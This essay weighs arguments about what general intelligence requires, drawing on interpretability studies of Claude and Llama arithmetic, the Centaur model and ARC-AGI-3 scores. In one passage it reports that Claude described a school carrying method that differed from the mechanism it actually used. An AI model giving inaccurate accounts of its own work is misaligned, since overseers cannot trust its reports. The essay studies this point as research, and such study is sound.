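In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of their February 2026 reply to Chen and colleagues, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then do the same with new ones. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. Similarly, language models often matched human judgments of the reliability of news sources but relied on different criteria.

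They also argue that benchmark scores are poor evidence of flexibility. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on similar material. In one study they cite, medical AI models remained accurate when key inputs were missing but became unstable after minor changes. A model that reaches the right diagnosis without the information needed to make it is probably using some other method, which may not work on real patients.

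This is a strong case against inferring general intelligence from a set of benchmark scores. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues go too far in saying that similar behaviour provides no insight into whether the underlying processes support good judgement. In their own news experiment, the difference was visible in behaviour, because the models gave confident verdicts where people withheld judgement. Testers can detect this by recording confidence as well as verdicts, without examining the model's internals. Testing the pigeons on more varied pictures would likewise have revealed more about what they had learned.

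They identify missing abilities, such as correcting errors, coping with new situations and pursuing goals over a long period. A machine that acquired all of these by a method no human uses would meet their standard, so their argument does not support the idea that general intelligence needs human mechanisms.

They come closer to that idea when they discuss models that have solved open problems in mathematics. They discount these results because, on their reading of the mathematician Terence Tao, the models mainly search through existing techniques and recombine them quickly. But if that process reliably solved unfamiliar problems in many fields, it would be flexible by their own definition. They reasonably doubt that it does, but their doubt is about results, so newer systems could remove it.

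Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Such a figure depends on prices, regulation and how quickly firms reorganise, as well as on what AI can do.

### Causal models and learning from little

Brenden Lake and colleagues argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017) that human-like flexibility depends on causal models, compositional knowledge and the ability to learn from a few examples. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) describes their paper as a catalogue of what any human-like learner must start with, including an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds.

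A causal model represents what makes things happen. A barometer's needle usually falls before a storm, but someone who knows how the weather affects the needle also knows that pushing it down will not bring rain. Compositional knowledge consists of parts that a learner can combine in new ways. Both kinds help a learner manage with few examples, because many situations that seem new are new arrangements of familiar parts.

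In Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), the philosopher Raphaël Millière describes an image model that could draw a pelican riding a bicycle but, when asked for a bicycle riding a pelican, kept drawing the pelican on top. A seven-year-old girl who had never been asked for such a thing drew it immediately. The model could draw both objects but did not combine them in the unusual order. This is an anecdote about one unnamed model, so it illustrates the claim but is weak evidence for it.

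Later systems have weakened part of the claim. Language models acquired a wide range of skills without any built-in intuitive physics or psychology, so those skills do not require either as a starting point. The models can also learn some new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, as they did with Lampinen's nested sentences. But they can do this only after training on far more text than any child hears, and Millière still lists data efficiency among the main things AI lacks. Whether this counts against their generality depends on whether generality is defined to include efficiency, as it is in Chollet's definition.

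The evidence on causal reasoning is also mixed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question: what tends to occur together, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. Bakshi reports that leading models scored nearly full marks on the lowest level of CLadder, a test built around these levels, but much lower on the other two. Reasoning models have since narrowed the gap on questions about interventions, but as of early 2026 their scores still dropped sharply when testers renamed the variables or changed the causal structure.

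Lake and colleagues' requirement for causal knowledge is the most convincing of the three, because the argument for it does not depend on how people think. Pearl showed that correlations cannot establish what an intervention would do without causal assumptions. For example, two drugs may be equally common among patients who recover, even though only one helps. This limit applies to any reasoner, so a general intelligence that has to choose actions needs some causal knowledge, but it need not store or use that knowledge as a brain does.

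### Bodies and societies

Several definitions of AGI, including Hendrycks and colleagues', cover only cognitive tasks. Melanie Mitchell doubts that anyone can separate these from physical ones. One of her examples in Scienceline is a robot loading a dishwasher when a dog wanders over and licks the plates. Realising that the plates now need rinsing again is a cognitive task, but it arises only in the middle of the physical job of loading them.

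The example shows that testing a machine only through text can miss important abilities, but not that a machine needs a body to have them. People who argue that a body is necessary usually cite evidence about how human thought develops. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argue that we build abstract concepts out of bodily experience, as when we speak of "grasping" an idea or of prices going "up". The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients who could still reason logically but made bad decisions because they had lost access to the bodily signals that normally influence choices.

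Evidence from Damasio's patients suggests that human decision-making relies on bodily signals, but not that every possible decision-maker does. Similarly, an electric car stops without its battery, but other cars run on petrol. Bakshi, who is sympathetic to embodiment, also says that the evidence does not support the strong claim that a machine needs a body to be generally intelligent. Bakshi defends the moderate claim that a body provides cognitive structures that training on language cannot. Some recent robots do learn from real movements, but they start from models already trained on text and images, whereas a child handles things before it can talk. This difference in order matters only if it leaves the robot unable to do something the child can do, which the order alone does not show.

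Another of Mitchell's examples suggests that having a body isn't enough. Drivers reported that their Teslas braked unexpectedly at a billboard showing a police officer holding up a stop sign. The cars had cameras and moved around the real world, but they didn't know that a picture of a stop sign is not an instruction to stop. A system could plausibly learn that from text.

A body supplies feedback. According to work by Alison Gopnik and colleagues, children as young as two learn what causes what by handling things and seeing what happens. A program that runs its own code and reads the error messages also gets feedback from its actions, though from a much narrower world. That may be enough for an AI colleague in mathematics or software, but laboratory chemistry also requires a person or machine to handle the flasks.

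The argument from social life is similar. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich holds that human intelligence depends on knowledge that accumulates over generations, and he describes small, isolated populations that lost technologies their ancestors had. Bakshi adds that language models have access to the products of this process but do not take part in it. This explains well why humans as a group know so much, but it is less convincing as a requirement for each intelligent individual, since an educated person stranded alone on an island would still be generally intelligent. Participation also depends partly on other people. If scientists checked, used and corrected a machine's results, and the machine learned from the corrections, it is hard to see what further participation Bakshi could ask for.

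### Understanding and life

The philosopher John Searle's 1980 objection would apply even to a machine that did everything well. In his "Chinese Room" thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives slips of paper with Chinese writing on them. The person writes replies in Chinese by following a book of rules in English. The rules are so good that readers outside take the replies for a native speaker's, but the person understands none of the writing. Since the person is running a program, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

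A common reply is that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese even though the person inside does not. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book and still not understand. Philosophers still disagree about who is right, but the question of AGI does not depend on the answer, because the thought experiment assumes that the replies are as good as a native speaker's. If Searle is right, a machine could do everything that a general intelligence does without understanding anything. This would matter a great deal for how we ought to regard the machine, but it would not limit what the machine could do. Searle also thought that a mind needs causal powers equivalent to the brain's, but he left open whether something other than nerve cells could have them.

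In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), the biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that AGI is impossible within the current framework of AI research, however large the models become. In his view, the agency of organisms rests on autopoiesis, their ability to manufacture themselves. For example, the chemistry inside a bacterium builds the membrane that holds it in. Algorithms do not manufacture themselves, so Jaeger considers "AI agent" a gross misnomer. He thinks the models' architecture is "too flat" to allow the circular organisation that natural agency requires.

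Jaeger is entitled to reserve the word "agency" for things that make themselves, but this definition doesn't by itself limit the general intelligence of machines. To establish a limit, he also has to show that machines will lack some ability unless they make themselves. In later work with John Vervaeke, Denis Walsh and others, Jaeger proposed that this ability is picking out what is relevant. An organism has to do this to turn a vague situation into a definite question before it can reason about a problem. They argue that the ability comes from the organisation of living things and that no algorithm can fully capture it.

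This version is better because it is testable. A machine asked why an experiment has stopped working has to decide whether the temperature, the supplier or the new technician matters. If machines keep handling such requests badly however much they improve at other tasks, that would support Jaeger and his co-authors. Living organisation isn't necessary for handling them well if machines do so as well as good scientists. A proof that algorithms can't capture relevance completely would not settle the question, because people also overlook relevant things and are still generally intelligent.

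### The intractability argument

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant that human thought is a form of computation and that some program could reproduce it. They then claim to prove that no practical method could find such a program by learning from data.

Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. A situation s is a string of up to n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might display in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, below some maximum size, for which

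Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, so if people might display 2 of 16 possible behaviours, it is one in eight. The last term, ε(n), is the margin by which the program must beat guessing. It may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as the chance of success is not negligible.

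According to the theorem, this undemanding task is intractable, meaning the resources it needs grow faster than any fixed power of n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here somebody supplies pairs, each consisting of a string of bits x and a single bit y, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program can predict y from x every time, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. An earlier result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that finding out which is intractable. Suppose, however, that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Then one could proceed as follows:

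1. Give the method the pairs, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh pairs.
3. Repeat this enough times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, conclude that a perfect program exists. If it does not, conclude that none does.

This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible. So Ingenia's fast method cannot exist.

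Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the first step. The pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including patterns scrambled by a cryptographic function. Human behaviour is far more regular; people's chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. A method could therefore learn from human behaviour but fail on the scrambled pairs. The proof leaves open whether a fast method can learn human behaviour, because it shows only that no fast method can learn every efficiently generated pattern, which computer scientists already knew.

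Guerzhoy applies the same proof to other tasks to show that it must be flawed. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to human beings, so if the proof were valid, it would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to tell pictures of below-average brightness from brighter ones, which is in fact easy. Goldfeder and colleagues' use of the no-free-lunch theorem has the same weakness.

A defender of the proof could point out that people can carry out scrambling procedures too. Guerzhoy replies that people usually do this on paper, and that the task may become learnable if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, failure to predict the result is unsurprising and is little evidence about intelligence. He does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable. A successful proof either way would need to describe human behaviour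 precisely and account for learning methods that suit it.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either an exponentially unlikely event took place or P = NP, which would mean that many problems computer scientists believe to be intractable are not. He finds the second easier to believe. The argument is a useful check on claims that no physical process could feasibly create intelligence. It has less force against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution worked by trial and error on organisms in the world over billions of years, not by learning from records of human behaviour.

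Even a repaired theorem might not apply to machines unlike us. It counts a program as successful only when it does something a person might do, so a program would fail if it solved a problem in a way no person would think of. One could redefine B_s as the set of all good solutions, human or not. But then the proof would need to show that the problems a general intelligence faces are as hard to learn as arbitrary patterns, which is the same gap that Guerzhoy found. If human behaviour turned out to be unlearnable, the natural conclusion would be that any general machine we build from data will be unlike a human.

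van Rooij and colleagues have a narrower target as well, the claim that AGI is inevitable. They are right that nobody has proved this, and Guerzhoy agrees with them.

### Constraints on any general intelligence

Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, takes a position between requiring human processes and requiring only results. A general intelligence may be made of anything, but it must have certain properties. Bakshi defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information, and then looks for its preconditions in AI research, anthropology, law and economics. A candidate has to pass four tests:

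- Any general intelligence must need the property, which rules out features that humans merely happen to have.
- The property must not follow from another one on the list or form part of it.
- It must belong to a level of description that no other entry covers, such as computation, development or the rules of an institution.
- At least two independent lines of research must support it.

The list of candidates fell from thirty to twenty-three, mostly through mergers. Bakshi examines six of them in depth: symbol grounding, causal reasoning, embodiment, cultural transmission, participation in institutions, and the ability to deal with others who have their own interests and private information. The other seventeen, including curiosity, error correction and a model of oneself, are provisional.

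Symbol grounding, the requirement that symbols connect to the things they stand for, is demanding but not biological. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system that only relates symbols to other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more Chinese. Bakshi thinks that adding pictures to a model's training does not ground its symbols, which is disputed, but allows that a machine could ground them through artificial sensors.

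Bakshi also argues that the constraints cannot be reduced to one another, and infers that no single design advance can produce AGI. This doesn't follow, because one cause can have several distinct effects. Better food, for example, makes a population both taller and longer-lived. To make the claim testable, Bakshi predicts that scores for grounding and causal reasoning will not be strongly correlated across model families. A correlation above 0.7 across at least ten families would count against the prediction. But if larger models do better at everything, the scores could be strongly correlated even though the two abilities are distinct.

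The paper's main example of progress that did not transfer is also out of date. OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% on the first set of ARC puzzles in December 2024, but similar models scored from under 10% to roughly 20% on the second. Astra has since done very well on the third.

The hardest problem for any such list is that it starts from one example. Humans have causal knowledge, bodies, childhoods, institutions and a need for sleep, and studying humans alone cannot show which of these general intelligence requires. Bakshi acknowledges this and relies on the necessity test to separate them, but the test provides no way to find out which properties are necessary. Bakshi's version is also too easy to pass, because it keeps any property whose absence would make a system fall short in "some non-trivial class of domains". A person who cannot see will fall short at judging paintings, so sight would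 qualify, and blind people would not be generally intelligent. Some of the legal requirements have a different fault. Bakshi says that an ungrounded system cannot be a party to a contract, but that depends on the law, which a legislature could change without changing the machine.

Better evidence of necessity can come from the tasks themselves, as with Pearl's argument about interventions. It can also come from people who lack a sense or can barely move, other animals, and increasingly machines, because they have some of the features that humans normally have together without the others. A machine that coped with a very wide range of unfamiliar problems without a body would show that a body is unnecessary, whatever role bodies play in human development. Bakshi concedes that the case for necessity is stronger for symbol grounding and causal reasoning than for embodiment and social intelligence.

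## How alike language models and human minds are inside

Both sides of the dispute over human-like processes make claims about how present machines work. Researchers can check some of these claims by following a single calculation through a network, or by comparing a model's judgements and mistakes with people's. These comparisons can give different answers because, as *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains using Marr's three levels, a system may reach human-like judgements through internal representations that are nothing like ours. Most of the detailed findings concern models from 2024, so they are better evidence about language models in general than about the strongest systems of 2026.

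### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Nobody programs a language model to add. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and any method of addition it learns is hidden in those numbers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the method that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, uses to add 36 and 59.

The units of a network are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can name. To find out what a feature does in arithmetic, the team gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded which sums activated the feature. They then worked backwards from the answer 95, calculated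 how much each active feature had contributed to the next, and dropped the weak connections.

The resulting diagram has two main parallel routes. One handles rough size, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other handles the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

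The diagram describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested it by changing the activity in Claude itself. When they reversed the features for a final 6, Claude answered 98, which keeps the correct tens digit but has the last digit of 9 + 9. When they reversed the features for a final 9, Claude answered 91, although by the same reasoning it should have answered 92.

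The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach and not the one in the diagram. They traced the answer 95 in this exchange as well and found the same features as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests a reason. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating written explanations, but it had to learn to do arithmetic without any such help. (People misdescribe their own reasoning too, so the mismatch is not in itself a difference from us.)

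Claude's method of addition is partly familiar. Like most people, the model has memorised the addition table for single digits, and people also estimate when they want a quick answer. The unfamiliar part is that Claude combines the estimate with the last digit to get the answer, without carrying.

The memorised table is partly a consequence of how networks are built. A unit adds up a contribution from each of the two numbers and becomes active if the total is high enough. A unit that responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also have to respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two pairs draw on the same four contributions. So no unit can detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers, and the network needs an intermediate stage that recognises particular pairs. Children, by contrast, have the table because teachers make them learn it.

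The model also uses the feature for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic exercises. For example, the feature was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1995 (1959 + 36). When the team replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which would not have happened if the model had simply memorised the answer to "36 + 59".

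These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those they saw only a fraction of what the model was doing. Their diagrams also leave out how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. According to Anthropic, a person needs several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words, whereas newer models may write thousands of words before they answer.

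### Months on a number circle

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a related method in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. To find the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It represents each number by its position on several circles. On the circle with a period of 10, for example, 14 has the same position as 4.

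Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plainer account from the company that employs several of the researchers, works through 6 + 8 one circle at a time. On the circle for 2, 6 and 8 both leave remainder 0, so the result is 0. On the circle for 5, they leave 1 and 3, which add to 4. On the circle for 10, they add to 14, which leaves 4. All three results fit 4 as well as 14, so something else, presumably the larger and less precise circles, must supply the rough size. Millière and Rathkopf's point about machines that add in unfamiliar ways therefore applies to a real model, one that roughly matches the invented example of adding by remainders.

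The team tested this by copying part of the model's internal state from one question into another. Copying from "6 + 8" into a question about months made the model answer February. Across months, weekdays and hours, such transfers gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time. Copying from a question about months into an ordinary sum made the model give the total, such as 14, over 60% of the time, counting cases where it oddly said 114 instead. The same 28 units, about 0.2% of their layer, did the adding in every task. But to control the answer through the circles alone, the team had to amplify the signal to ten times its natural strength, so the circles are probably not the whole mechanism.

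The study did not include people. Goodfire suspects that readers solve the problem differently, by stepping through the months or picturing them in a ring. Some do, but others surely number the months, add, and subtract 12, which is close to what Llama does. Whether Llama's procedure counts as human-like again depends on how detailed the description is, because people often turn months into numbers but don't ordinarily add on several circles at once.

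### Intermediate steps that people would recognise

Some of Claude's internal processing looks more familiar. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activates features for Texas and then features for outputting "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, its output changed to "Sacramento". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside these two steps.

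The team also gave Claude the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude began the second line, although the team had expected it to improvise until the last word and then find a rhyme. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined, and cannot tell whether the other half lacked it or their tools missed it.

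Both cases show that a system trained to predict the next word can work through intermediate steps and prepare for words further ahead. They are weaker evidence that these steps work like a person's. Researchers name the features themselves and can name only what they recognise, so this kind of method will tend to reveal the familiar parts of a network and leave the strange parts as unexplained error.

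### Same verdict, different reasons

There is no standard procedure for judging whether a news source is reliable, so researchers compare the reasons behind the verdicts. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) reports the news experiment that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, which compared six models with expert ratings and with people who followed the same structured procedure. The models often agreed with the experts, but according to the statement reprinted in MindBlog's *The illusion of judgment in LLMs* (2025), they "may rely on lexical associations and statistical priors", meaning links between words and expectations formed in training, instead of considering the context as people would.

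An earlier version, Loru, Nudo and colleagues' *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), had three models label the reliability of 2,302 news sites from their homepage text, without a definition of reliability. The models flagged 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard, a rating company, considers unreliable. GPT-4o mini also flagged 33% of those that NewsGuard considers reliable. The models disagreed about sites of middling credibility. GPT-4o mini called 75% of them unreliable, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash only about half. All three misjudged reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable sites of the centre or left.

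NewsGuard's criteria include editorial standards and whether an outlet corrects its mistakes. When the models listed the words on each homepage that mattered most to their verdicts, they often listed "local news" for reliable sites, and politicians' names and "deep state" for unreliable ones. These lists are only weak evidence that the models' criteria differ from NewsGuard's. A homepage seldom shows how an outlet handles corrections, so the models may have relied on wording because they had little else. The lists are also the models' own accounts of their reasons, and Claude's account of how it did addition was wrong. The political pattern is stronger evidence of a difference because it appears in the verdicts themselves.

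The later study deals with the first weakness by giving models and people the same procedure. Researchers writing in Scientific American go further, claiming that models often match people "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning". They describe a reader who considers the outlet's record and whether such events usually unfold the way the story says. Plenty of readers do less, and someone on an unfamiliar site will probably go by its tone as well. The evidence better supports the more cautious wording, "may rely".

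Expert ratings and the official answers to many benchmarks are also poor guides to what people in general think. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people a sample of 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks, mostly about social or moral judgement and humour. On average, participants agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time. They agreed 45% of the time on whether a remark was supportive, which is worse than guessing. The remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is officially "unsupportive", but participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average. A model that got full marks on these benchmarks would be less like people than a model whose answers were as divided as theirs.

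### Centaur

Centaur is an attempt to make a language model behave as people do. Marcel Binz and colleagues took Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on human choices. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, the training data cover more than ten million decisions from 160 psychological experiments, written out as text. Centaur predicted the choices of participants in its test data, and it also worked under some changes to the experiments. Its internal activity became more closely aligned with human brain activity. Binz and colleagues present it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

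*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* calls this kind of reasoning the "ascription fallacy". The fallacy is to treat human-level performance as a sign of human-like mechanisms, and then to explain the machine with theories devised for people. Centaur was trained to agree with people, so its agreement is expected. Like the agreement over news sources, it need not come from a shared mechanism.

The paper backs this up with the two-step task, a standard experiment on learning from reward. The participant's first choice usually leads to one particular second choice and occasionally to another, and only the second choice can earn a reward. Suppose a reward follows an unusual transition. Someone who repeats what worked will make the same first choice again, while someone who uses the structure of the task will switch, because the other option leads more often to the second choice where the reward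 was. General-purpose models that had no training on the task, but had access to a description of its structure, fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did in some comparisons. Models without Centaur's extra training also aligned closely with brain activity.

These results undermine the inference from a good fit to a shared mechanism, but they do not establish that Centaur works differently from a person. A difference that is not statistically significant may still exist, and one task is too little evidence to generalize to 160 experiments. The paper's rating scale also counts how closely a system's structure follows that of the natural system, so an unfamiliar design scores lower however well it performs. That is reasonable for the paper's purpose, which is to judge whether Centaur explains human thought, but a test of general intelligence that used this scale would assume from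 the start that humanlike structure matters.

### Do networks and brains converge?

If very different systems came to represent the world in the same way, that would suggest the task allows few alternatives. There is some evidence of such convergence among neural networks. According to Goodfire, several teams have found that different language models represent numbers as points on circles. Feucht and colleagues point out that small networks trained only on remainder arithmetic also use a repeating code.

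A single model can also represent ideas in similar ways across languages. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, Claude uses the same core features for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, then produces the answer in the right one. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. A comparison of two models is only weak evidence that representations become more uniform with size.

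Networks that learn from similar text by similar methods could converge for reasons unrelated to brains. Evidence connecting them to brains is harder to interpret, because their activity can match when both have dealt with the same material. Any system that learns about the calendar, for example, is likely to represent April as close to May. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* makes this objection to Centaur's alignment with brain scans, because the model and the participants had dealt with the same tasks and descriptions.

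The way Llama handles months shows how misleading a similarity between a model and a person can be. When Llama reads the name of a month, its activity arranges the months in a ring, much as a person might picture them. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find this ring at the point where the model combines the month with the number to be added. The ring reappeared several layers later, after the addition. Llama can therefore represent the months much as a person might, yet add to them by some means other than moving round the ring.

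### Unlike us but general, like us but limited

An unfamiliar procedure can cover a wide range of cases. Claude's feature for 6 and 9 is active in sums, citations and tables of astronomical measurements, and Llama uses one set of units for four kinds of question. Llama makes mistakes about months, but often not because of its strange arithmetic. In 63% of the transfers from questions it had answered wrongly, such as the month twenty months after October, the model had the correct total (here 30) but failed to turn it back into a month.

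Similarity to human minds can limit a system's abilities. A version of Centaur that matched participants' choices perfectly would repeat their mistakes, so it would do no better than they did on a problem they couldn't solve.

Inner differences between a model and a human mind matter to generality when they change how each handles a new case. If a model rates news sites by their wording, a propagandist can earn a good rating by writing in a neutral tone. The trick is less likely to work on a reader who checks whether the site corrects its errors. A tester who knows that the model relies on wording could test it on well-written but unreliable sites.

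## Robustness on unfamiliar problems

Critics of current AI expect machines that work unlike people, such as a model that rates news sites by their wording, to handle familiar cases but fail where no person would. Defenders reply that people have blind spots too, which we overlook because we share them, and that machines' gaps are closing. The best recent evidence for the defenders comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games, and a well-known example for the critics comes from the board game Go.

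### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces two earlier sets of ARC puzzles, on which high scores had become hard to interpret. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports that the best competition entry solved about 20% of the first set's private puzzles in 2020 and 53.5% in 2024. The winner on the harder second set scored 24% in 2025. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen's winning system scored 91.25% on the same set without internet access, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

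Some of this progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of them, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes something like this has happened with leading models, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. This is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data, but it doesn't show how much the material helped.

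Each ARC-AGI-3 game therefore has to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. As a practical check, the designers asked whether one program could solve two of the games while being less than half as long as two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols, and assume only basic ideas such as that objects persist, bounce and can be inside one another. A game then proceeds as follows:

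1. The player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to sixteen colours. People see it as a picture, while models receive it as text.
2. The player chooses an action, which may be one of five keys, "undo", or a click on a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win.
3. The game shows the result and waits. Thinking is free, and only actions that affect the game count.
4. When the player reaches the hidden goal, the next level begins. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

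A system's score on a level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the number the system takes, squared. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who completed that level. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it gets (10/20)² = 25% for the level, and if it takes 100 it gets 1%. Because of the squaring, blind trial and error scores close to zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%.

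A slightly slow learner that finished every level of every game with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%. A system with gaps in its abilities could get about the same score by playing most levels perfectly and never solving the rest.

### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize (2026) launched the test on 25 March with the claim that humans score 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. The human figure means that somebody has solved every game, not that a typical person would. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed it, sending the rest back for revision. Up to eight of the ten may therefore have failed a game that was kept. OpenAI later estimated from the official logs of the public games that the average tester scored 48%.

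The selection also favours people in a less obvious way. The foundation tried out 414 candidate games, and its published sets contain 135. Games that nearly everybody found baffling were excluded unless the designers changed them. This is reasonable for a test of what people can do and machines cannot, but it prevents the test from revealing human blind spots. A test built only from games that some machine could solve would make people look fragile.

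### From under 1% to 99.9%

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.50%, according to the foundation's revised paper of April 2026. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. All these scores come from private games.

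TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. With the standard harness for both, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for one generation of models.

Astra, run in the Provider Adapter at its maximum reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. The baseline excludes everyone who failed the level, so beating it is harder than beating the median person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Instead, it found that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

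Astra did this in a way few people would. It wrote itself terse, algebra-like notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate experiment that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added others for combat and the guards' patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. A person playing the same game in the test centre had no code or scratch pad.

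The foundation also held its 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3. Chen's team came second, 1.40 percentage points behind the winner and 11.86 ahead of the team from NVIDIA, which came third.

### The model or the whole system

The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between actions, in a form outsiders can't read, and summarises the conversation when it grows too long.

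OpenAI had criticised the standard setup in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most 42 complete grids at one character per cell. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to about a sixth.

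For Astra, memory mattered more than how hard the model was set to reason:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory might also explain the odd result in the middle column, where a model does worse with a little reasoning than with none. With private reasoning switched off, a model has to do any thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. ARC Prize does not offer this explanation, and nobody seems to have tested it.

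The foundation objects to harnesses in general because they can contain human intelligence. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The researchers had apparently supplied a strategy that suited only some games.

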